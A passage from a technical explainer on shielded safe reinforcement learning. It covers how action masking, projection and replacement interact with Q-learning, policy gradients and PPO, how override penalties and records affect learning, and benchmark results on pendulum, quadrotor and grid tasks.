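which is 9, even though the agent never receives any reward. With a γ of 0.99, it would be 99. If the maximum excluded the blocked action, the equation would be w = 0.9w, and the estimate would approach the correct value of 0.

An agent that interacts with its environment normally corrects such errors, because when it overestimates an action, it tries that action and gets a worse result than it predicted. *For SALE* (2023) says this is why researchers don't usually consider extrapolation error a problem in online learning. If the algorithm credits only executed actions, a shield removes this correction for blocked ones, so the agent learns about them offline while still learning about allowed actions online. The offline studies used fixed datasets, not shields, so they don't show how large the errors become with a shield.

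With continuous actions, the algorithm can't find the maximum by checking a list of allowed actions. Methods such as soft actor-critic instead train a critic, a network that estimates Q-values, and use the action the policy proposes as the next action in the target. Markgraf and colleagues point out that if the critic trains on executed actions, the algorithm also has to project this next action before using the critic to estimate its value.

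In the earlier steering example, the unsafe command 0.9 had an estimated value of 6, and its projection had a value of 3. If the policy proposes that command in the next state, and the discount factor is also 0.9, an unfiltered target would include 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and a filtered target would include 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the filtered version with soft actor-critic. The method stores both the proposed and the executed action, trains the critic on the executed one, and filters each new proposal before using it in the target. The filter therefore runs during updates as well as at every step in the environment.

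A learned shield can have the same gap in its own data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety critic that learns how close the system will come to failure. Its training data comes from a policy that tries to stay safe, which for a robot handling a bag might mean never grasping it. The critic therefore sees few of the actions the robot would use to do its task, such as dragging the bag across a table, but it has to judge those actions at deployment.

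## Policy gradients when actions are replaced

Q-learning can learn from the result of any action, whoever chose it. Policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO are less flexible because they learn by changing the probabilities of the policy's own choices. Each update uses the probability of the action in the learning tuple, but when the shield overrides the policy, the executed action is not the one the policy chose.

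### Where the override enters the gradient

Consider a single decision, like the one in B on the ledge. If π(a) is the probability of action a and R(a) is the return that follows it, the expected return is

J = Σ π(a) R(a), summed over the actions a

The policy has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient ∇J gives the direction in which to change them so that J rises fastest. Only π depends on the parameters, so

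∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a)

The agent can't calculate this sum, because it doesn't know the return of every action. But ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), which turns the sum into an average over the policy's own choices:

∇J = E[ R(a) ∇log π(a) ]

The agent can estimate this average by acting. The term ∇log π(a), called the score, is the direction that makes action a more likely. In longer episodes, the same formula applies at each step, using the return from that step onward.

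Suppose a post-posed shield executes φ(a) when the policy proposes a. The expected return is then Σ π(a) R(φ(a)), and the same derivation gives

∇J = E[ R(φ(a)) ∇log π(a) ]

The shield replaces the proposed action a with φ(a), which changes the return but not the score, ∇log π(a). An algorithm that uses the proposed action in the score therefore gets an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the filtered MDP. If it uses the executed action, it averages R(φ(a)) ∇log π(φ(a)) instead. That average is generally not the gradient of any useful objective, because the derivation requires the action in the score to be sampled from π, and φ(a) is not.

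The result also holds for continuous actions. Markgraf and colleagues explain that Gros and colleagues proved the gradient under projection is unbiased if the algorithm multiplies the value of the executed action by the score of the proposed one.

### The ledge with one logit

A policy network usually outputs a number called a logit for each action, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. With two actions, one logit z is enough. In B, the policy proposes careful with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and dash with probability 1 − p. The score is 1 − p for careful and −p for dash.

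Behind the shield, both proposals return 3. If the algorithm credits the proposed action, the average update to z is

p × 3 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 3 × (−p) = 0

This is correct for the filtered MDP, in which neither proposal is better. Individual updates still move z up or down, so the policy may drift toward either action by chance.

If the algorithm credits the executed action, every tuple contains careful and the average update is 3(1 − p). This is always positive, so the agent learns to propose careful, but only because the return is positive. If careful returned −3 and dash still returned −10, the average update would be −3(1 − p), and the agent would learn to propose dash, the worse action. The shield would replace dash with careful every time, so the agent would never experience the −10.

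Most algorithms reduce noise by subtracting a baseline from the return, usually a critic's estimate of the state's value. The difference is the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than expected. With credit to the proposed action, any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged. With credit to the executed action, adding a constant c to every return shifts the average update for an action's logit by

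c × (how often the shield lets the action through or substitutes it − how often the policy proposes it)

In B, an exact baseline of 3 makes every advantage zero and removes the bias. But if the critic's estimate is 4, the updates favor dash, and if it is 2, they favor careful. Critics are often this inaccurate early in training.

Even an exact baseline isn't enough when there are several safe actions. Suppose B also has the safe action crawl, which returns 1, and the shield replaces dash with crawl. If the policy proposes each action a third of the time, the average updates to the three logits are:

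| Action | Credit to the proposed action | Credit to the executed action |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | +0.44 | +0.44 |
| Crawl | −0.22 | −0.44 |
| Dash | −0.22 | 0 |

When the executed action gets the credit, crawl takes the blame for the poor results of proposing dash.

### PPO's probability ratio

PPO performs several updates on each batch of data, and the policy changes in the meantime. To correct for this, it multiplies each advantage by the ratio

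π_new(a) / π_old(a)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a ratio above 1 means the action is more likely under the new policy than under the old one. PPO clips the ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2, to discourage large policy changes.

The correction assumes that the old policy drew the actions. Suppose the old policy proposed the action careful only 1% of the time. Behind the shield, careful still appears in every tuple from B, so PPO gives it 100 times the weight it should have. If the new policy proposes careful 2% of the time, the ratio is 2, far outside the clipping range, although the policy has barely changed.

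A similar problem occurs with continuous actions. Suppose a policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, and the shield caps them at 1. If the tuple contains the executed 1, the ratio reaches 1.2 once the mean has moved down by about 0.02, compared with about 0.1 for an ordinary proposal of 2.5. PPO works normally if the tuple contains the proposal and its original probability.

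*SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a different solution for agents that sometimes hand control to a recovery policy. Its version of PPO leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update, so the numerator and denominator of the probability ratio both refer to the main policy. The paper proves that the remaining score terms give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the return that the two policies earn together. Dividing by the number of remaining steps, which varies at random, introduces a small bias that shrinks as batches get larger.

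Leaving out steps does not always work for post-posed shields. On the ledge, it would remove exactly the episodes in which the agent proposed dash. The average update would be 3p(1 − p) instead of 0, and its sign would again depend on the sign of the return.

### Why off-policy actor-critics are more tolerant

Off-policy actor-critic algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, can store executed actions without this bias. A tuple that records a return of 3 after the action "careful" is correct evidence about that action, whether the agent or the shield chose it. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* argues that a critic trained on executed actions estimates the value of the filtered policy, as long as its targets also use filtered actions.

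The policy update doesn't need the probability of the stored action either. The policy generates a new action for the stored state, and the algorithm shifts it toward actions with higher critic values. An override in the data therefore can't cause the algorithm to compute a score for the wrong action.

This tolerance has limits, because the extrapolation errors described in the previous section can still shift the policy toward blocked actions. The Koopman paper also doesn't claim to guarantee that each update improves the policy, and instead reports how often the filter intervenes. The next section includes a benchmark that compares different choices of stored action.

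### What masking does to the gradient

With a preemptive shield, the policy chooses the executed action, but it samples from the masked distribution instead of the one the network would produce without a mask. The update has to use the masked distribution too. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, illustrate this with a single decision among four actions that have equal logits and each give a return of 1.

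Without a mask, each action has a probability of 25%. If the agent picks the first, the update to the logits is

(0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

Now suppose the third action is invalid. The mask replaces its logit with a very large negative number before the softmax, which leaves the other three with a probability of one third each. The update becomes

(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

A masked logit gets no gradient because it no longer affects any probability. Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting gradient is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, so the gradient can pass through the mask.

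Another way to write the masked score is

∇log π_masked(a) = ∇log π(a) − ∇log Z

where Z is the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to the allowed actions. The last term corrects for the choices that the mask rules out.

*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that masked logits get no gradient, so a poor result lowers the probability of an allowed action but not that of a masked one. The masked action can therefore end up with the higher logit, which has no effect until someone removes the mask.

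Training without a mask has a different drawback. An action that is invalid in most states may be essential in a few, such as opening the door in a building with one exit. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that when an agent learns to avoid an action where it is invalid, features shared across the network can also make the agent less likely to choose it in states it hasn't visited. The agent may almost never try to open the door when it first reaches it.

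### Masking only when the agent samples

A programmer might apply the mask when the agent samples an action but then calculate the update from the unmasked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. It leaves out the correction term, so it has the same bias as crediting executed actions.

In their four-action example, the correct average update is zero because every action returns 1. Naive masking raises each allowed logit by an average of 0.08 and lowers the invalid one by 0.25. If every action returned −1, naive masking would raise the invalid logit by 0.25.

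Huang and Ontañón tested both versions with PPO in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which the agent earned rewards for harvesting resources. On the largest map, the agent had to select a unit from 576 cells, and usually only two of them contained a unit it could use. The mask covered this choice and the choice of attack target. Each result is an average over four runs of 500,000 steps:

| Map | Final return, full masking | Final return, naive masking | Training needed, full masking | Training needed, naive masking |
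|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 9% | 12% |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 11% | 14% |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 11% | 31% |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 18% | 49% |

"Training needed" is the share of the run that passed before the agent solved the task. Naive masking took much longer on large maps but reached similar final returns. On the smallest map, its return was higher because the agent learned to cross the map for more resources. Naive masking also changed the policy far more between updates than any other method in the study. Huang and Ontañón think this could cause trouble in harder tasks.

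The mask must be applied to both the new and old policies when calculating PPO's probability ratio, as *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) explains for an agent that divides goods fairly. Suppose the unmasked probability of an action is 0.2 both before and after an update, but the total probability of the allowed actions rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent's actual probability of taking the action falls from 0.4 to 0.25, so the correct ratio is 0.625. The unmasked ratio is 1, which doesn't show the change. The program can store each mask with its experience tuple or recalculate it during the update.

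### When many proposals lead to the same action

Under projection, an unbiased gradient can still be almost useless. Take the policy with a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a cap of 1. Suppose the best action is 0, and the return falls by 1 for each unit the action is above 0. The agent should lower its mean, but a proposal changes the return only if it is below 1, which is four standard deviations below the mean. Only about 3 proposals in 100,000 are that low.

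In all other cases, the shield executes 1 and the return is −1. A batch of 2,000 steps has only a 6% chance of containing any proposal that lets the agent observe a better action. Lowering the mean does increase the expected return, but the slope is about 1/30,000 of its value well inside the safe range.

Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. They point out that it affects any critic that takes the proposed action as input, because a perfect critic would assign the same value to all proposals that lead to the same executed action.

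*Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same trap for actions that exceed a fixed limit. A normal distribution will eventually produce a useful sample, but learning can be very slow. The paper's method widens the distribution when the critic is flat. In the example, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2 would put 16% of the proposals below the cap.

### Gradients for clipped actions

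Capping an action at a fixed limit is a simple form of projection, and many robot controllers do it because motors have limits. Standard policy gradients do not account for the cap, so if the agent proposes 2.8 and then 3.4, the scores point in opposite directions even though the cap turns both actions into 1. These differences add noise to the updates without adding information.

Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, remove this noise by giving every proposal beyond the limit the same score. In place of the probability density of the exact proposal, they use the total probability of exceeding the limit:

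∇log P(a ≥ 1)

In the example, this score is always about 0.0003 for capped proposals, while the standard score varies with a standard deviation of 2. Fujita and Maeda prove that their estimate is unbiased and never has a higher variance than the standard one.

As in their method, an algorithm can credit the executed action without bias by using the probability that the policy and shield together produce it. On the ledge, the policy and shield always produce careful in B, so the gradient of its log probability is zero, which matches the correct gradient for the filtered MDP.

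Fujita and Maeda tested the method on ten simulated robot tasks, with 50 runs per setting. They measured the area under the learning curve, which reflects learning speed and final performance. After 1 million steps, the method had significantly improved PPO on seven tasks and TRPO, a related algorithm that uses larger batches, on four. In a test of 10 million steps, it improved PPO's result on a humanoid walking task by 17%. On a task where the humanoid had to stand up, standard PPO did about 3% better.

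The method reduces noise but doesn't supply the missing signal, so a policy far outside the limits still learns slowly. It is also hard to apply to most shields. Fujita and Maeda assume that each part of the action has its own limits and that the policy draws the parts independently. For a safe set with a more complicated shape, the probability of each projected action generally has no simple formula. Even for ordinary action limits, *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) described the correction as one of the less common modifications to PPO.

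### Projection in the environment or in the policy

A designer can treat projection as part of the environment or build it into the policy as a final layer. Projection in the environment is hidden from the learning algorithm. A differentiable layer also calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action, and the algorithm uses this in the policy update.

The choice makes no difference for some algorithms. Markgraf and colleagues prove that A2C, which uses a stochastic policy and a critic that takes only the state as input, makes exactly the same updates in both cases. Their theory does not cover PPO or soft actor-critic.

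The choice does matter for TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy. TD3 improves the policy's action by following the slope of the critic. If projection is part of the environment, the critic should be flat beyond the safe limit. In practice, the critic is an imperfect neural network, and its errors can create enough slope to keep changing the policy's action.

With a differentiable layer, the slope beyond the limit disappears for a different reason. Suppose an action has two parts, x and y, and x must not exceed 1. The layer projects a proposal of (3, 0.5) to (1, 0.5). A small change in x has no effect on the executed action, while a change in y passes through fully. The Jacobian, a table of these effects, is

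| | Change in proposed x | Change in proposed y |
|---|---|---|
| Change in executed x | 0 | 0 |
| Change in executed y | 0 | 1 |

The Jacobian's rank, the number of independent directions in which the executed action can still move, is 1 instead of 2. If the best safe action is (0.2, 0.8), the policy can learn the right value of y, but gets no signal to reduce x and stays at (1, 0.8). If y were also above a limit, the Jacobian would contain only zeros and the policy would get no signal. A better critic would not help, because the layer multiplies the critic's slope by zero.

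Researchers have tried to restore the missing signal by adding a term to the policy's loss. One option is a distance loss, which moves each proposed action toward its projection onto the safe set. Its gradient shrinks as the action approaches the edge of the safe set, so it can bring the policy to the edge but not inside. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a penalty critic, which learns to predict the total distance penalty over future steps. In their illustrations, the critic's gradient moved the policy into the interior of the safe set.

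They compared these methods with TD3 on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and running a building's heating and battery. They trained each method seven times. The table shows average returns, with the best of four weights for each extra term:

| Task | Projection in the environment | Differentiable layer | Layer with distance loss | Layer with penalty critic |
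|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

The plain layer did clearly worse than projection in the environment on three tasks, partly because several of its runs never converged. Adding either extra term fixed most of this. The distance loss did best when there were obstacles, where the best safe action is usually at the edge of the safe set. Results varied a lot between runs, and choosing the best weight after seeing the results favors the last two columns. The layer also took about 3 to 12 times as much computation, because the program has to differentiate through an optimization problem.

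Stochastic policies can also suffer badly from aliasing. On the pendulum, plain A2C averaged a return of −177, and the safeguard intervened about 170 times per episode. Adding a distance loss on the policy's mean raised the return to about −7. But in the obstacle task, the same loss lowered A2C's return from −19 to −25, even at the best weight.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) combines PPO with a similar loss. The loss reduces the mismatch between proposed and executed actions. It also keeps corrections small, which matters because the paper's filter relies on a linear approximation that is less accurate for larger corrections.

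### Continuous action masking

Continuous action masking avoids aliasing by mapping the whole range of proposals into the safe set. In the earlier steering example, rescaling turns 0.8 into 0.32 and 0.9 into 0.36. The two proposals still lead to different actions, so the agent can learn which is better. The slope of the executed action with respect to the proposed one is 0.4 everywhere, while under projection it is 1 inside the safe range and 0 outside.

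*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), by Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, extends the method from boxes to more general shapes and applies it to four benchmark tasks. One version, the ray mask, moves each action in a straight line toward the center of the safe set.

The difference is especially important when the algorithm calculates gradients through a simulator, because it then has no random sampling to help it escape a flat region. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, shows that projection can remove the gradient completely here and leave the policy stuck indefinitely. The paper considers the ray mask as an alternative, which requires more information about the shape of the safe set than projection does.

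### Probabilistic logic shields

Masks and projections treat each action as either safe or unsafe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use a probability of safety instead. A logic program combines uncertain sensor readings with rules such as "accelerating toward an obstacle usually causes a crash", and calculates P(safe | s, a) for every action. The shielded policy is

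π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

where P_π(safe | s) is the average safety of the actions under the original policy.

For example, suppose there is an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating into one causes a crash 90% of the time. The probability that accelerating is safe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If braking is always safe and the policy chooses each action half the time, the average safety is 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22, and the average safety rises to about 0.84.

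If every probability of safety is 0 or 1, the formula becomes ordinary masking. In general, the score has the same structure as a masked score:

∇log π⁺(a | s) = ∇log π(a | s) − ∇log P_π(safe | s)

Yang and colleagues argue that many earlier shields leave out the last term. Those shields reject proposed actions until one is safe, and the algorithm then updates as if the unshielded policy had chosen that action. The learner therefore optimizes a policy that includes actions it can never execute, which breaks a standard condition for convergence. With perfect safety information, the corrected gradient restores the usual guarantees of policy-gradient methods.

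When safety is uncertain, the agent sometimes still takes a dangerous action, and a high reward would reinforce that action. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, −log P_π⁺(safe | s), which is zero only if the shielded policy is completely safe. The logic program rates every available action, so the agent also learns about the safety of actions it didn't execute.

They compared their method with unshielded PPO and a rejection-based shield in two grid games and a car-racing game, using five runs of 600,000 steps. With perfect sensors, their method had 50% fewer violations than PPO and 26% fewer than the rejection-based shield, with slightly higher returns than both. In the racing game, the rejection-based shield had 18% more violations than PPO because its sensors didn't account for the car's momentum.

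The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting the gradient, because the new method also adds a safety loss. In a separate test, using both parts led to 11% fewer violations than the corrected policy gradient alone and 25% fewer than the safety loss alone. All of these agents still committed some violations. Unlike a strict shield, the method only makes dangerous actions less likely, much like the guide robot's suppression factor.

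Looking further ahead improves the results but quickly increases computation time. In one of the grid games, extending the safety check from one step to three reduced the normalized violation score from 0.82 to 0.57 and raised the return from 0.81 to 0.86. It also increased the time for one evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds, and a fourth step would have taken it to 27 seconds. The method handles only discrete actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) extends the method to options, which are skills that last for several steps, and notes that writing multi-step predictions directly into the logic program can be cumbersome.

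## What the agent is told after an override

After an override, the designer chooses which action to credit, and can also record both actions or subtract a penalty from the reward. In the ledge example, these choices determine whether an agent that keeps proposing dash has any reason to stop.

### Four ways to record an override

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record. In all of them, the next state is the one that the executed action led to. Suppose the agent proposes dash in B, the shield executes careful, and the penalty is 1:

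| Record | What the algorithm stores | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, plain reward | dash, 3 | Dash is as good as careful |
| Proposed action, with penalty | dash, 2 | Dash is worse than careful |
| Executed action | careful, 3 | Careful is worth 3, and nothing about dash |
| Both | dash, 2 and careful, 3 | Careful is worth 3, and dash is worse |

The first two records suit on-policy algorithms, but recording the executed action biases policy-gradient updates (see the previous section). Storing both records lets the agent learn twice from one step but doesn't remove that bias.

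Of the 13 general-purpose replacement and projection methods that the survey classifies this way, six used the penalty, five used the proposed action with the plain reward, and two used the executed action alone. A masked agent is never overridden, so there is less to decide about what to tell it. With continuous actions, rescaling changes nearly every action, so storing the rescaled command would cause inconsistencies.

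### Constant and proportional penalties

A constant penalty subtracts the same amount p for every override. A proportional penalty grows with the size of the correction, and Markgraf and colleagues give the squared distance as a common choice:

penalty = w × (distance between proposed and executed action)²

The designer sets the weight w. In the steering example, where the safe commands lie between −0.4 and 0.4, a w of 1 gives a penalty of 0.25 for a proposal of 0.9 and 0.01 for a proposal of 0.5. A constant penalty is the same for both.

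This difference matters most when the policy is far outside the safe set. Take the policy from the previous section, with a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a cap of 1. Nearly all its proposals trigger the shield, so a constant penalty lowers nearly all its returns by the same amount. As the agent lowers its mean, the expected penalty falls at a rate of only about 0.0003p per unit. With the squared-distance penalty, the rate is about 4w per unit, which gives the agent a clear direction for improvement.

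Near the edge of the safe set, the constant penalty gives a clearer signal than the squared-distance penalty. A steering command of 0.41 adds a squared-distance penalty of only 0.0001w, so the agent has little reason to prefer 0.4. A designer can combine the two penalties.

Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with proportional penalties often outperformed agents with constant penalties or none, and say that Bejarano and colleagues confirmed this on a real quadrotor in 2025. Markgraf and colleagues also warn that a reward penalty can't restore the signal that a differentiable projection layer removes.

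### How a penalty changes the ledge

If Q-learning credits the proposed action, its estimate for dash approaches 3 − p, while careful is still worth 3, so any positive penalty p breaks the tie in favor of careful. The highest action value in B remains 3, so walking is worth 2.7 however large the penalty is.

A policy-gradient agent also learns to prefer careful. If it proposes careful with probability q, the average update to its logit was zero without a penalty and is now

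q(1 − q)p

This is always positive, but it is small when the agent rarely proposes the careful action. It is about 0.01p when q is 1%, compared with 0.25p when q is 50%.

The penalty can also make an agent avoid B altogether. If SARSA explores 20% of the time, it still proposes dash on one visit in ten. B is then worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (3 − p) = 3 − 0.1p, and walking is worth nine tenths of that:

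| Penalty | Value of B | Value of walking | What SARSA learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.61 | walk |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | walk |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.80 | leave |
| 13 | 1.7 | 1.53 | leave |

When the penalty is above about 7.8, walking is worth less to the agent than the 2 it gets for leaving, so it gives up the better safe path. At a penalty of 13, a proposed dash is worth −10, the same as without a shield. The agent is then as cautious as an unshielded one, even though the shield prevents it from falling.

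Less exploration reduces the distortion. With a penalty of 10, SARSA walks again if it explores less than about 16% of the time.

A Q-value includes future rewards, so a penalty for overrides also lowers the value of actions that lead to later overrides. Markgraf and colleagues show that the penalized Q-value equals the ordinary Q-value minus the discounted penalties the agent can expect from then on. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid states in which it expects overrides, as well as the proposals that cause them.

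On the ledge, Q-learning is immune only once its values converge, and a real run can stop well before that. In the 15×9 grid world from 2017, the only Q-learning robot that found the optimal path received no override penalty.

### When a penalty is harmless

Adding terms to the reward to guide learning is called reward shaping. One well-known form of it never changes which policies are optimal. It gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

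γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward at each step. If the potential is zero when an episode ends, the discounted terms cancel over the episode except for the starting state's potential. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount.

An override penalty generally isn't a form of potential-based shaping. Dash and careful both end the episode behind the shield, so potential-based shaping would add the same amount to both. The penalty applies only to dash, so it breaks the tie between them and doesn't preserve every optimal policy.

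But a penalty leaves the best achievable return unchanged if the agent can always propose the shield's substitute action itself and have it accepted without a penalty. Then for every policy that triggers overrides, another policy behaves identically and incurs no penalty. The only change to the set of optimal policies is that those that rely on overrides are no longer in it. Markgraf and colleagues say that a penalty changes the optimization goal, which is true in that it changes the values of policies that trigger the shield.

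This argument needs an agent that can find the best policy and stop exploring. It also fails in some practical designs:

- **The agent can't propose the substitute.** Suppose the agent can only dash or halt in B, and a separate controller performs the careful action after an override. The best policy is to walk and propose dash. With a penalty above about 0.78, even Q-learning leaves at A, since halting earns nothing.
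- **No proposal prevents the override.** A person may step in front of a robot whatever it proposes. If a route earns R and always triggers k overrides, a penalty above R/k makes the route worthless, ignoring discounting.
- **The policy stays random near the edge.** Suppose the best steering command is 0.4, the highest safe one, and the policy adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a mean of 0.4, the shield overrides half its proposals, compared with about 2% at a mean of 0.2. A constant penalty of 1 makes 0.2 the better choice unless steering at 0.4 earns about 0.48 more per step.

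Exploring less in dangerous states would reduce this last problem. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) proposes making the policy less random as the safety margin shrinks. On the ledge, exploring 2% of the time in B instead of 20% would raise SARSA's threshold from 7.8 to 78.

### A benchmark of the four records

In 2022, Krasowski and colleagues compared the records on two control tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum and keeping a simulated quadrotor hovering at a fixed point in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. The quadrotor task is harder, with six state variables and two action variables, compared with two and one for the pendulum.

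They tested action replacement, projection and masking with five algorithms: TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC), deep Q-learning, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions. Every method used the same safe set. They trained each configuration ten times, with each run lasting 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the quadrotor.

No shielded agent broke the safety rule. Averaged over the five algorithms on the quadrotor, the penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest overrides with both replacement and projection. Agents with the penalty also outperformed the average unshielded agent. The penalty was a constant, and the reward shown in the learning curves excludes it, so it doesn't directly affect the comparison.

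The results for individual algorithms vary more. The table shows the average reward over 30 test episodes on the quadrotor with the shield on. Values closer to zero are better. Replacement here means choosing a safe action at random.

| Override and record | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | Deep Q-learning | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, proposed action | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
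| Replacement, penalty | −0.28 | −0.11 | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Replacement, executed action | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Replacement, both | −0.36 | −0.38 | −0.21 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| Projection, proposed action | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.09 | −0.20 |
| Projection, penalty | −0.33 | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Projection, executed action | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
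| Projection, both | −0.39 | −0.35 | −0.21 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between episodes, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.16. The penalty most clearly helped continuous PPO with replacement and discrete PPO with projection. It made almost no difference to SAC.

Krasowski and colleagues conclude from the averaged learning curves that storing the executed action helps with projection but hurts with replacement. They attribute this to replacement changing the action more, which makes the policy less likely to have chosen the executed action. In the final tests, however, the results differ more clearly between on-policy and off-policy algorithms. Storing the executed action made both versions of PPO worse with either kind of override. TD3 and deep Q-learning improved slightly with projection, and the off-policy algorithms changed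 little with replacement. Across all five algorithms, the final reward with projection averaged −0.27 when the executed action was stored and −0.24 when the proposed action was stored with the plain reward.

These results fit the gradient bias described in the previous section. When the shield replaced unsafe actions, the PPO agents that stored only executed actions still triggered it on 82% and 86% of steps in the final tests. Their updates contained no record of the unsafe proposals, so nothing directly taught them to stop making them.

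The next table shows how often the shield changed the agent's action in the same tests. The first number in each pair is for the proposed action with the plain reward, and the second is for the penalty. The failsafe controller was a second form of replacement.

| Algorithm | Random replacement | Failsafe replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 23% → 10% | 27% → 8% | 47% → 44% |
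| PPO, discrete | 2% → 0% | 41% → 1% | 46% → 2% |
| TD3 | 12% → 13% | 5% → 5% | 26% → 26% |
| Deep Q-learning | 0% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 12% → 0% |
| SAC | 5% → 5% | 17% → 4% | 52% → 49% |

Projection generally led to more overrides than random replacement. Krasowski and colleagues say this is likely because projection takes an action on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can therefore shrink the agent's options quickly. A random safe action is more likely to move the system away from the edge.

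On the quadrotor, masking with TD3 earned a reward of −0.16, better than any replacement or projection method. But with continuous PPO it earned −0.43, which was among the worst.

On the pendulum, most combinations ended with rewards between about −0.06 and −0.15 and almost no overrides. The main exceptions were the PPO agents that used projection and stored only the executed action. The continuous version averaged a reward of −1.14 and triggered the shield on 76% of steps, and the discrete version averaged −0.52 and triggered it on 28%. When these agents also stored the proposed action with a penalty, their rewards rose to −0.07 and −0.09, respectively. On the quadrotor, the same change helped PPO much less.

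Krasowski and colleagues recommend using a penalty where possible and storing the executed action only when the algorithm is off-policy. They warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning and that an agent might exploit the penalty in unintended ways.

### When a fixed penalty is hard to tune

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested penalties for triggering the shield in Point-Button, a task where a simulated robot has to reach the correct button while avoiding moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention didn't change how often a PPO agent triggered the shield. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent put avoiding the shield above everything else, and its performance dropped sharply.

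Safety and reward may conflict more in Point-Button than in the quadrotor task. The quadrotor's target position is safe, so an agent that flies well rarely needs the shield. In Point-Button, obstacles can move into the robot's path, so the agent can avoid interventions most reliably by not pursuing the buttons.

Thumm and colleagues tried to reduce interventions without choosing a penalty. Their shield checks the robot several times during each action and brakes if it can't verify the next step. A second check evaluates the whole action before it starts and can change it early enough to avoid emergency braking. They tested two versions of this check. Proactive replacement samples random actions until one passes, and proactive projection shortens the planned movement to its longest collision-free part.

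They compared these with constrained reinforcement learning, which penalizes each intervention and automatically adjusts the penalty to keep the number of interventions below a limit. The designer therefore chooses the limit instead of the penalty.

In two navigation tasks, each at two difficulty levels, proactive projection greatly reduced interventions but slightly lowered return. Its return was still higher than the constrained agent's. Proactive replacement was less effective because it often failed to find a safe random action.

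In a second experiment, a robot arm had to reach a target next to a moving person. The ordinary shielded agent triggered the failsafe controller on 2.5% of steps. Both proactive methods reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement did so with no loss of performance, and projection with a slight loss. The constrained agent didn't learn a suitable policy even after extensive tuning.

These figures count only failsafe interventions. The proactive checks also override the agent's actions, so the fall from 2.5% to 0.25% doesn't show that the agent itself proposed safer actions. A penalty can teach it to do so, while a proactive check mainly makes the corrections less abrupt.

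### Learning from forbidden actions

An algorithm can also use the fact that the shield rejected an action without changing the reward. The extra loss term that Seurin and colleagues used in 2019, called the frontier loss, does this by enforcing a rule with a margin m of 0.1:

Q(s, forbidden action) ≤ lowest Q(s, valid action) − m

Whenever the algorithm's estimates break this rule, it adds a squared loss with half the weight of the ordinary Q-learning loss. On the ledge, if the only valid action in B is worth 3, the loss pushes the estimate for dash down to 2.9. If B also contains the safe action crawl, worth 1, the loss pushes that estimate down to 0.9.

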